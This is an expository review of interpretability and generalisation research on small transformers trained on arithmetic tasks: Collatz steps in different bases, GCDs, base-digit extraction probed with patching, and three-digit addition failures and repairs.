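| Digit | Carry out in base 6 | Carry out in base 8 |
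|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | No such digit | 2 |
| 7 | No such digit | 2 |

In base 6, each digit of n determines the carry it produces, regardless of the carry coming in. Each digit of 3n+1 therefore depends on only two digits of n, the one in the same position and the one to its right. In base 8, the carry from a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry coming in, much like a column that sums to 9 in ordinary addition, so a carry's effect can travel across a run of these digits.

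Take n=173, for which 3n+1 is 520. In base 6, 173 is 445 and 520 is 2224. In base 8, 173 is 255, which consists entirely of the two difficult digits:

| Position in base 8 | Calculation | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×5 + 1 = 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Eights | 3×5 + 2 = 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Sixty-fours | 3×2 + 2 = 8 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 1010. Changing the last digit of the input from 5 to 1 gives 169 in both bases, and 3n+1 becomes 508. In base 6 the answer changes from 2224 to 2204, a difference of one digit. In base 8 it changes from 1010 to 774, so every digit is different and the answer is shorter.

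Halving is local in even bases. It runs from left to right, and the remainder passed to the next digit depends only on whether the current digit is odd. In an odd base, that remainder also depends on all the digits to the left. Since tripling is local in bases divisible by 3, both operations are local in multiples of 6, which may also help explain why bases 12, 24, 36 and 48 were among the best for long steps.

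### How many different numbers a network needs

Networks needed several times fewer different training integers to generalise in bases where the current digit determines the carry. They generalised after a long delay only when the training set had few different integers. Power and colleagues had already linked this delay to the amount of data, and these results show that the amount needed depends on how the numbers are written.

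Gomezjurado Gonzalez chose three comparisons between bases before training, and the resulting order matched the prediction from the carry structure. Choosing them in advance matters because, with many bases to compare, it would be easy to find a property that fits the results afterwards. The length of the numbers does not explain the order, because it would favour base 8 over base 6, as no number is longer in base 8 than in base 6.

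Carry structure also predicted the easy bases in two other tasks. When 5n+1 replaces 3n+1, both operations are local in bases that are multiples of 10, and for division by 3, they are local in multiples of 3. The predictions also held for decoder-only networks and for three network sizes.

Having more different examples doesn't always help when the total amount of training is fixed. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained GCD networks in base 1000 on about a billion examples each and varied how many of those were distinct:

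| Distinct pairs | GCDs up to 100 that the networks got right |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 |
| 5 million | 38 |
| 25 million | 62 |
| 50 million | 60 |
| 100 million | 37 |
| Almost all pairs new | 27 |

With 1 or 5 million pairs, the networks overfitted. With 25 million, each pair appeared about 42 times, and the networks did much better than with unlimited new pairs. Repetition helped even more clearly in multiplication modulo 67 with inputs up to a million. After 600 million examples, none of the 30 networks trained on new pairs had learned the task, whereas 7 of the 25 trained on a repeated set of 50 million pairs reached 99% accuracy.

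Repeating only part of the training data can also help a network. Charton and Kempe took a GCD training set of 100 million pairs and repeated a random 50,000 of them about 3,000 times each. This raised the number of correct GCDs from 37 to 69. Choosing the repeated pairs more carefully did not improve the result further.

These results are compatible with those for single Collatz steps, where the long delay appears only with few different integers. Charton and Kempe worked with millions of distinct pairs and did not see the delay that defines grokking. A network that sees each pair only once may never get a strong enough signal from any of them, but nobody has established why repetition helps.

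### Short carries, frozen encoders and untrained ones

The carry calculation is the same at every position, so a network that had learned the full rule should be able to apply it however far a carry travels. An earlier version of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's paper tested this by removing from the training data all odd numbers for which calculating 3n+1 takes more than two carries. Accuracy on even numbers stayed at 99.9%, but on odd numbers it levelled off at 38.3%, compared with about 91.5% in normal training. So the network learned a rule for short carries that did not extend to longer ones. Training on extra numbers with long carries left accuracy on odd numbers at 91.5% and reduced accuracy on even numbers to 26.9%.

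The earlier version also examined which half of the network causes the delay. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took the encoder from a fully trained network, froze its weights and trained a new decoder with it. The new decoder improved rapidly at first in all three runs. The opposite combination, a trained decoder with a new encoder, stalled or got worse in all three. This suggested that the encoder learns the relevant arithmetic early and that the decoder takes much longer to learn to use it.

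The frozen encoder was less helpful by the end of training. After 200,000 steps, two of the runs with a frozen encoder had reached 54.4% and 93.6%, while two networks trained normally had reached 94.4% and 96.4%. The test also can't show that the encoder learns early, since the frozen encoder came from a finished network. Showing that would require freezing encoders from different stages of training and comparing them.

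The Collatz encoder was of little use for GCDs. With the encoder frozen and a new decoder on top, the model got 63.2% of GCDs right, compared with 72.6% for a network trained from scratch. If the test pairs were random, always answering 1 would have scored 61%. With a frozen GCD encoder, accuracy on Collatz steps was only 9.5%. Collatz steps take one number as input and GCDs take two, which may account for much of the failure.

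The main evidence for early learning came from linear probes. After 2,000 training steps in base 8, probes on the encoder could recover the second and third binary digits from the end of n with over 99% accuracy, long before the network could calculate Collatz steps. But the current version of the paper, from October 2026, reports that probes recover this kind of information about n just as accurately from an encoder with random weights. In base 8, the last digit of the input is the remainder on division by 8, which determines both binary digits, and random layers can preserve that information without computing anything.

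This kind of probe therefore needs an untrained network as a control. A score that rises during training is better evidence that the encoder has changed. In the earlier version, the probe's score for the fourth binary digit from the end rose from 68% to about 96% over 130,000 steps, though the decoder may not use that digit.

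## Reading a digit in another base: quantities that are present but not used

Probes can recover a remainder from an untrained encoder because the digits of the input already contain it. A network can also represent a quantity that is much harder to read from its input without using it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives an example from networks trained to report one digit of a number written in another base.

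### The task and the procedure it suggests

Each question gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a position D, counted from the right with the units as position 0. The answer is the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The networks write this digit as two decimal digits. Some questions ask for the position just beyond the highest digit, where the answer is 00.

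The formula suggests a procedure with four stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. For N=255 and B=16, the stages are:

| D | B^D | N/B^D | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 00 |

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random seeds. The training examples contained only questions and answers, with no targets for the power or the quotient. During training, N, B and D appeared in every possible order, each marked by its letter. During testing, they appeared in the order N, B, D.

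For each network, the researchers set aside 100 numbers and five bases for testing, and excluded from training every question that combined one of those numbers with one of those bases. If 255 and 16 were both set aside, the network was trained on 255 in other bases and on other numbers in base 16, but never on 255 in base 16. On the excluded combinations, two networks got every answer right and the third got 99.50% right, for an average of 99.83%.

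The networks had therefore not just memorised the answers. But this is a weak test of generalisation, because training covered about 97% of all pairs of N and B, and neighbouring numbers often share a digit. In base 16, for example, every number from 240 to 255 has 15 in position 1.

### What the probes recover

In the test questions, the token that holds the value of D comes after N and B, so attention can gather all three there, making it a natural place to compute a quotient. Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes at every position and layer and scored them by R², the share of a quantity's variance that a probe explains. They also tried to predict each quantity directly from N, B and D with a linear formula.

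| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N/B^D rounded down | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in roughly the order of the four stages, so it would be easy to conclude that the network carries them out.

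Results from untrained networks weaken that conclusion. Probes recovered much of the power and the quotient from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for the power at layer 0, but never more than 33% for the quotients at the D position. For the answer, it closed 89% of the gap. Part of the gain for the answer is unsurprising, because by the second output position a trained network has usually written the first digit correctly and an untrained one has not.

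The probe test's design may also have made the power easy to recover. The held-out questions used only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations of B and D. The researchers shuffled the questions before splitting them into fitting and scoring sets, so most combinations probably appeared in both. With 384 numbers in each internal vector, a probe might learn a separate value for each combination even if the network never calculated a power.

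### What the output takes from the D position

To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat first stopped the output positions from attending to the D position in selected layers, leaving all other attention unchanged.

| Layers blocked | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

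With every layer blocked, the network does about as well as it would by always answering 00, which scores roughly 30% in base 20. The most important reading happens early, as networks that could read the D position only in layers 0 and 1 still got 91% of answers right. Attention in layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produced. The quotient is easiest to recover after layer 2, which is too late for either layer to read it. But probes could also recover it fairly well from earlier states, so the timing doesn't show what information the output uses.

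Patching does. The researchers ran the network on one question, but whenever an output position attended to the D position, they supplied the vectors from a second question, the donor. In every layer, the output therefore saw the donor's D position and the original question's N and B. They used three donors for each question, which differed from it only in N, only in B or only in D. The examples below are for an original question with N=255, B=16 and D=1, whose answer is 15:

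| Donor differs in | Example | Donor's own answer | Kept the original answer | Switched to the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | N=100 | 06 | 100% | 0% |
| B | B=10 | 05 | 100% | 0% |
| D | D=2 | 00 | 0% | 99.84% |

Donors that differed in N or B never changed the answer, so the output takes only the value of D from the D position and doesn't rely on it for the quotient or the power. If the output took the quotient from this position and then used the original base for the remainder, the donor with N=100 would supply 6.25 and change the answer to 06. The donor with B=10 would supply 25.5 and change the answer to 09, since 25 mod 16 is 9. If the output took only the power from this position, the donor with B=10 would also change the answer to 09, because the output would divide 255 by 10 instead of 16.

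Patching layer 1 alone had a weaker and more variable effect. When D differed, 68% of answers switched to the donor's on average, with 43% switching in one network and about 80% in the other two. A 5-layer network trained for comparison gave similar results, with 99.87% of its answers switching when all layers were patched.

### Routes that meet at the output

N, B and D might still come together elsewhere before the output. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. They worked backwards from the output, kept each route whose removal clearly lowered accuracy, and then blocked the rest. The remaining circuit contained about 28% of the possible connections between positions, or 20% when they counted each layer separately. It got 93.4% of held-out answers right.

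In this circuit, the digits of N, the digits of B and the value of D reach the output by largely separate routes. Of the 18 connections found in at least one of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. Twenty-seven checks with different search thresholds found no stable connection that combined N, B and D before the output. The D position receives information only from the letter that marks it, so it has no evident way to compute a quotient, yet the network still answers most questions correctly.

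The researchers found that the D position doesn't send a power or a quotient to the output. They did not analyze how the output positions turn N, B and D into a digit. That computation could still be structured arithmetic, and the network might even compute a power and a quotient there.

Darade and Thorat suggest one reason why a quotient can be readable where nothing uses it. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a transformation that helps at the output also acts on the vector at the D position. It may produce related quantities there as a side effect.

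### The same gap in other networks

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the directions they used had little effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Patching located this step in second-layer attention, since restoring the state just before it repaired no answers and restoring the state just after it repaired them all.

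Their evidence is convincing partly because each intervention had a control and the different methods agreed about the attention step. The result for nesting depth needs more careful interpretation. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that attention uses for matching and found that the readable directions help determine where the network attends. Removing a direction from the residual stream had not revealed this effect.

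A network can also use a state from which a probe recovers little information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the study of image models that count objects, used pairs of images that shared one object. In the middle layers, probes recovered little information about the total count from the state at that object's position. Yet copying that state from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes at object positions were over 90% accurate, but copying the states at those positions no longer changed the answer.

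Sometimes a network does use a quantity that can be read from it. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* looks in trained networks for the intermediate results of programs written in RASP-L, a language for describing what transformers can compute. For several tasks, linear probes recovered these results, and interventions showed that the directions the probes used were crucial for accuracy.

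### What would show that a network uses an intermediate result

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. Even an intervention shows only what happens when someone changes a state in the tested way on the tested inputs, which isn't enough to call something *the* mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a part can matter to an answer without doing the job a researcher has assigned to it. For example, the value at the D position matters a great deal, but its job is not to supply a quotient.

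A strong case that a network uses an intermediate result would include the following:

- A probe recovers the result more accurately than it can from the raw input or an untrained network, including for values that it was not fitted on.
- Removing the result damages the answers that depend on it, and does more damage than removing a random part of the same size.
- Replacing it with a value from another problem gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. The most useful replacements are those for which rival algorithms predict different answers, like the 09 above.
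- The same replacement leaves alone any output that should not depend on it.
- All of this holds on new inputs, and when other parts of the network change too.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar standard for circuits and adds that a simpler replacement circuit should preserve the behaviour. Quirke and colleagues' tests of the carry algorithm met several of these conditions, since they combined ablation with swaps that changed only the carry. For the quotient at the D position, the third condition is the decisive failure, because replacing the quotient never changed the answer.

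### A carry that passes the swap test

Passing one of these tests isn't enough to show that a model uses a quantity, even when the result looks exactly right. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model that gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, using a method that learns which directions in the model's internal state to swap. If the method has found the carry, swapping in the values of those directions from 18+11, where nothing carries, should change the model's answer to 27+64 from 91 to 81. They found a pair of directions in which such swaps worked well.

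Removing both directions entirely reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after removing two random directions. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the supposed carry.

The learned swap had joined two unrelated directions in the model's state. One distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving the state along the other raises or lowers the answer by 10. The swap reads a difference along the first direction and writes it into the second, creating a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Sutter and colleagues could also connect carries to changes other than 10, which no correct method of addition would need. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof.

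More flexible methods make this problem worse. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that if researchers can translate between a network's states and an algorithm's in any way they like, nearly any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. In the experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), sufficiently complex translations could match an algorithm almost perfectly even to networks that couldn't do the task.

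Like ablation, a swap can put the network into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many methods and that such states can activate hidden circuits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this risk by adding pathways to language models that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. In a task about pronouns, 81–100% of successful learned swaps relied mainly on the added pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. Swaps can therefore succeed through hidden pathways, but how often this happens in ordinary models is much less clear.

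Darade and Thorat's patching is less vulnerable to both problems. They swapped whole vectors at a position chosen in advance, rather than searching for directions that would produce the effect they wanted. Also, when the donor differs only in D, the output receives a combination of N, B and D that could itself have been a question.

### What patching one part at a time can miss

The more serious objection concerns results where nothing happens, since other parts may be compensating. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the usual patching score mixes a part's own effect with an interaction, which depends on the state of the rest of the network. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the rest of the network runs on input r and the part has its state from input m. For inputs a and a′, the interaction is

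Y(a, a) − Y(a′, a) − Y(a, a′) + Y(a′, a′)

The interaction is zero if the two effects simply add up. In GPT-2, some attention heads that help the model choose a name in a sentence have low patching scores because they take over only when other heads stop working. When two inputs differed very little, scores with and without the interaction ranked heads almost identically, but in one test with less similar inputs, the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.15.

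Ablation and patching can disagree for a related reason, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised network. Suppose the right answer wins by a margin of 1, and two parts of the network each contribute 0.5. Removing either part leaves a margin of 0.5, so the answer stays the same. But patching one part with a state that contributes less than −0.5 makes the margin negative and changes the answer.

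Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which explanations a patching experiment can't distinguish. If one part of a network feeds another, patching the first also changes the second, but patching the second leaves the first unchanged. Researchers who patch one part at a time therefore never see the second in an independently chosen state after the first has changed, and explanations that differ only in that case fit the data equally well. In an idealised network with linear connections, and explanations limited to cubic formulas, these undetectable differences make up 30% of the dimensions for two parts and 71% for five. Researchers can detect them by changing both parts at once. When Kadu and colleagues did this for one connection in GPT-2's name circuit, the second part's effect typically changed by only 2.6%, so single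 patches can be reliable in practice.

Circuit searches have a similar weakness, since they can discard a route when another does the same job. A search may also have many acceptable results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined every possible circuit in a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It found 85 circuits that worked perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models doing a copying task. The circuits for common and rare words looked different but were largely interchangeable. The agreement among Darade and Thorat's three networks is therefore reassuring, but the same search rule produced all three circuits and may have favoured one kind of layout.

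The network might use the quotient in the digit task only as a backup, which the patching experiment could have missed. When the researchers patched the D position with a donor that had a different N, the output could still read the original N directly, so it may not have needed the quotient. This is less likely to matter because the sparse circuit answered 93.4% of questions correctly with no evident way to form a quotient at the D position. But the full network got 99.83% right, and no test shows what accounts for the difference. Blocking the output's access to the digits of N while leaving the D position intact would test for a backup directly. If the network's answers still depended on N, the D position could be supplying a quotient.

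## From two-digit to three-digit sums: what fails outside the training data

Patching can show which quantities a network uses, but only for the questions researchers try, and the network may still fail on other kinds of question. Shintani analyzed one such failure in tiny networks trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums and then asked to add three-digit numbers.

The examples use leading zeros to keep the layout fixed, as in 49+07=056, and the networks write the highest digit first. The smallest networks have one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers. Their training data contains all 200 rules of column addition. The networks still fail on 201+760=0961 and 782+289=1071, which need no other rules, so a missing rule can't explain these failures.

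### Why a random split tests so little

The usual test would hold out a random fifth of the two-digit sums. Shintani's baseline, which only recombines rules it has seen, gets all of those right because the remaining sums still cover every rule it needs. For example, the tens column of 82+89 needs the rule for 8+8 with an incoming carry. That rule applies in the tens column of 45 sums, one for each pair of units digits that creates a carry. It would be missing from the training data only if a random split put all 45 in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 in 10³².

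Other ways of dividing the same 10,000 sums give very different scores:

| Sums held out | Baseline | Baseline that also knows a+b = b+a |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| Certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Sums with sustained carries | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One order of the two numbers | 0.091 | 1.000 |

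In the splits where the baseline scored zero, every held-out sum needs at least one rule that is absent from the training data. These splits test whether a learner can infer a missing rule, so the zeros don't mean that the baseline failed to combine rules it knew. Moving to three digits instead tests whether a network that has seen every rule can apply those rules in a new column.

The choice of held-out examples also matters in other tasks. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained small networks to find the deepest path through a string of nested brackets, and held out strings of certain depths. Networks trained without written steps scored 94% when the held-out depths were chosen at random, 81% when they came from the middle of the range, 51% when they were the greatest and 40% when they were the smallest.

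### An extra zero

In Shintani's mildest test, adding a leading zero to each number cut exact match from 92% to 0.08%. The networks with this result learn a separate vector for each position. In training, the third character was always a plus sign, but in 049+007=0056 it is a digit, and the last three characters of the answer lie beyond the end of every training example. Nothing in training teaches such a network that the two layouts represent the same problem.

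Shintani also tried simplified versions of three position encodings that other researchers designed for arithmetic, and a network with no position information. All four scored below 0.1% on the new layout. But when the network was given the correct earlier characters, two of the encodings raised the share of characters it got right from 20% to 33% and 36%.

Only training on both layouts helped much, raising exact match on the new layout to 44% but lowering accuracy on the original from 92% to 59%. These networks still answered none of the true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 201+760, correctly.

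### The hundreds digit as a carry flag

In all 10,000 training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly by writing that carry in the hundreds place, without learning to add digits in the hundreds column. For 201+760, it would write 0 as the hundreds digit instead of 9, because 0+6 produces no carry. For 782+289, it would write 1 instead of 0, because the tens column produces a carry, as it does in 82+89=171.

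To check for this, Shintani compared the network's scores for the correct hundreds digit and the digit that the carry alone would give. A positive margin means that the carry digit scored higher. The networks had trained on both layouts, and some then received extra data. The control group got copies of sums already in the training set, while the targeted group got the same amount of data designed to separate the two digits.

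| Extra data | Exact match, no carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands | Average score margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.72% | +99 to +288 |
| Copies | 0.00% | 0.02% | 1.16% | +102 to +336 |
| Targeted | 3.32% | 4.50% | 2.50% | −110 to −30 |

A margin of 99 makes one digit about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The copies left the margins positive, so the reversal must come from the content of the targeted data, not its quantity. The share of attention that went to the lower digits also fell, from 64–70% to 35–44%.

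The margins alone don't establish that the network learned a carry flag, though that is a natural reading of these results. The margins compare the carry digit with the correct digit, which is usually between 2 and 9. A network that had never learned to write those digits in the hundreds place would also have a positive margin on most sums. Shintani acknowledges that the study does not trace the mechanism through the weights.

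### Correct upper digits, wrong lower ones

Exact-match accuracy does not show most of what the targeted data achieved. The networks now got the top two digits of the answer right in 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. But when those digits were right, the lower two were both right only 5% of the time. For 201+760, a network might get the 09 of 0961 right but not the 61.

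This seems odd, because the networks had practised the lower digits. A likely reason is that they write the highest digit first, so the upper digits are part of the input when they predict the lower ones. During the original training, 61 had only ever followed a hundreds digit of 0 or 1, so the networks had never had to predict it after a 9.

Shintani tested this with four more sets of extra data, all of the same size, starting from networks whose carry handling had already improved. The table shows exact match:

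| Extra data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper ones | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

More practice with the upper digits hardly helped. Networks trained on the combined data did best on all three kinds of sum. When they got the upper digits right, the whole answer was correct 74–76% of the time, up from 45–50%. Larger networks, with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, gave the same ranking and reached 72–75%.

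Of the remaining errors in those larger networks where the upper digits were correct, 95–97% were in the tens digit alone. The tens digit tended to be too low in sums with no carry out of the tens column, such as 201+760, and too high in sums with one, such as 782+289. In a final experiment with ten random seeds, data aimed at these two errors raised exact match on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, and beat the control in nine of the ten seeds.

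### How much the four stages explain

The stages come from separate experiments with different starting networks, so they aren't successive points in one network's training. The control in the recombination experiment already scored 31–42%, whereas the earlier networks had reached only 2.5–4.5% with targeted carry data. The order of the stages also reflects the order in which Shintani made the repairs, since an error in the tens digit is hard to notice while the hundreds digit is nearly always wrong.

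The repairs added data similar to the tests to the training set. The final 82% therefore measures how well a network adds three-digit numbers after training on such data, and is little evidence of how well it could generalize from two-digit sums alone. Because the controls were matched, the repairs do show which kind of data was missing at each point.

The networks' small size is another limitation. The best one-layer network still got 8% of two-digit sums wrong, even though it had trained on all of them, so some of the later failures may occur because the network never fully learned its original task. The results also come from one author's set-up, with no systematic comparison of network sizes, training settings or number formats. A larger network that writes the lowest digit first might fail in a different order or skip a stage.

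### What a finite test can establish

A network that passed every one of these tests could still be wrong on other inputs. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an error that random testing almost never finds. It considers two rules for comparing binary numbers, "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in 2ᵐ random pairs of m-bit numbers, or about one pair in a million for 20 bits. Random sampling can produce every possible pair, but the equal pairs needed to tell the rules apart are too rare to be likely to turn up.

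If a network gets all N sums right on a random test, its overall error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 10,000 sums, that is 0.03%. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers (with leading zeros allowed), so a perfect score is compatible with up to about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many examples it takes to guarantee that a network makes no mistakes in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They define a certificate for a class of networks as a set of questions with correct answers, chosen so that any network in the class that answers them all correctly must be correct on every input. A broader class needs a larger certificate because there are more possible networks to rule out.

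Their main result for transformers concerns networks that read n bits and answer yes or no. It compares a given design with a larger one that has one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in each position's vector. Certifying any function the original design can compute against the larger class takes at least 2ᵗ examples, for any t up to n. With t=n, that means testing every possible input. Yet some of these functions have small certificates within the original class, so the extra head makes them hard to certify.

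The proof builds a family of networks that are almost right:

1. Choose t of the input bits. They can form 2ᵗ patterns, and every input contains exactly one of them.
2. For each pattern, build a network that agrees with the correct one except on inputs with that pattern, where it gives a fixed answer that is wrong at least half the time. The paper calls these networks "deceivers".
3. A test question contains only one pattern, so it can expose at most one deceiver. Exposing all of them takes at least 2ᵗ questions.

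One head can recognise a pattern. It gives a score of 2 to each chosen position whose bit doesn't match the pattern, 1 to each whose bit does, and 0 to all other positions. The proof uses idealised attention, in which a head attends only to the positions with the highest score, so the head ignores the matching positions if there is even one mismatch. If every chosen bit matches, the head attends to those positions and sends a signal that overrides the answer.

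Certificates are still exponentially large if the number of permitted mistakes grows only polynomially with n. Permitting mistakes on a fixed percentage of all inputs makes small certificates possible, but that means permitting exponentially many mistakes.

All of this concerns networks that could exist, and training might rarely produce anything like a deceiver. The researchers therefore trained 150 transformers at each of three lengths to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. Each network first had to pass checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers from the training set and as many from a validation set, without a single error. For every pair, the checks included the correct sum and each wrong sum that differs from it in one bit. The larger held-out test then gave these results:

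| Length of the numbers | Held-out questions | Networks with errors | Median errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The ten faulty 10-bit networks had no errors in common. Ten questions would be enough to expose all ten networks, but only someone who already knew the errors could choose them. With questions drawn at random from the same test set, it takes 3,010,601 questions, nearly the whole set, to have a 95% chance of catching all ten networks, mainly because one network made only one mistake.

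These networks had step supervision as well as final answers, because the training loss also included targets for each column's sum, its carry and the correct bits of the answer. Networks trained only on answers could make more errors, or errors that overlap more, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The errors were also extremely rare, with a median of about one in 3.8 million questions among the 12-bit networks that made any. Part of the rise from 1 faulty network to 44 must come from the larger test sets, since the largest had 358 times as many questions as the smallest.

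The errors followed a pattern that a tester could use to find them more efficiently. For 10-bit numbers, 65 of the 72 questions that caused errors were either correct sums or sums with one of the three highest bits changed, although these made up only a third of the test. Focusing on such questions doesn't guarantee finding errors, since one of the 12-bit networks made none in this part of its test.

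Length adds a further difficulty because sums can be arbitrarily long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision and no position encodings agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on all longer inputs. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this length can be exponential in the size of the network. It also proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for a more general class of transformers.

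Another option is to prove a minimum accuracy from a model's weights instead of testing its outputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) did this for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, across 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked. No one seems to have produced such a proof for a trained network that adds long numbers.

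### A set of tests for a five-digit adder

No practical test can rule out every possible network, so it makes sense to test for the incomplete procedures that training is most likely to produce. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) does this with pretrained language models. A rule that uses only one column of lookahead gets the first digit of a sum right 97.4% of the time if all column totals from 0 to 18 are equally common. Gemma scored 97.1%. The similar averages are only a hint that Gemma follows this rule, but the rule also predicts that the errors will be in sums where the next column adds up to 9.

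Suppose a network has trained on random five-digit sums. The table lists some procedures it might have learned, the score each would get on random sums, and its results on three chosen ones:

| Procedure | Random sums | 20145+31256 | 44444+55556 | 44444+55555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores carries | 5% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Looks for a carry only in the next column | 83% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
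| Also follows a carry across one column | 98.65% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The same, but assumes that two or more 9s in a row always carry | 97.65% | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Complete carry rule | 100% | Right | Right | Right |

The last two sums differ by a single digit, but one answer is 100000 and the other is 99999. Testing only long carry chains would not expose the flaw in the fourth row's procedure, which gets those sums right for the wrong reason. A good test set therefore also needs near misses, in which the columns would pass on a carry but do not receive one.

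For numbers this short, a computer can test all of the hardest cases instead of a sample. Exactly a million five-digit sums have four upper columns that each add up to 9. In 450,000 of them a carry runs through all four columns, and the other 550,000 have no carry. A million random sums would include only about 45 with a carry through all four of these columns.

Other tests would change something besides the carries:

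- **Layout.** Write the same sums with an extra zero, as in 044444+055556=0100000. A network that has trained on only one layout will probably fail, so a second version trained on both layouts, using only small numbers in the longer one, would show whether anything else is wrong.
- **Order.** Swap the two numbers. The answer should stay the same, even for sums that the network gets wrong in one order.
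- **Digit pairs.** Leave out of the training data every sum with 7+8 in the hundreds column, but keep 7+8 in the other columns. A network with one rule for all columns should still solve 12734+41821, and one that learns each column separately may not.
- **Unusual numbers.** Zhao and colleagues tested numbers that differ only in their last digit, such as 314+316+311+319. Their networks got 99.98% of these right with two numbers and 97.07% with four.

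The results need to include more than exact match. Per-digit accuracy would have revealed the improvement in Shintani's upper digits, which exact match almost completely hid. Failure rates within each group of sums are also more informative than a description of the failures. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that nearly all of a model's errors on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But a random 20-digit sum has about ten carries, so nearly all of the correct answers would fit that description too.

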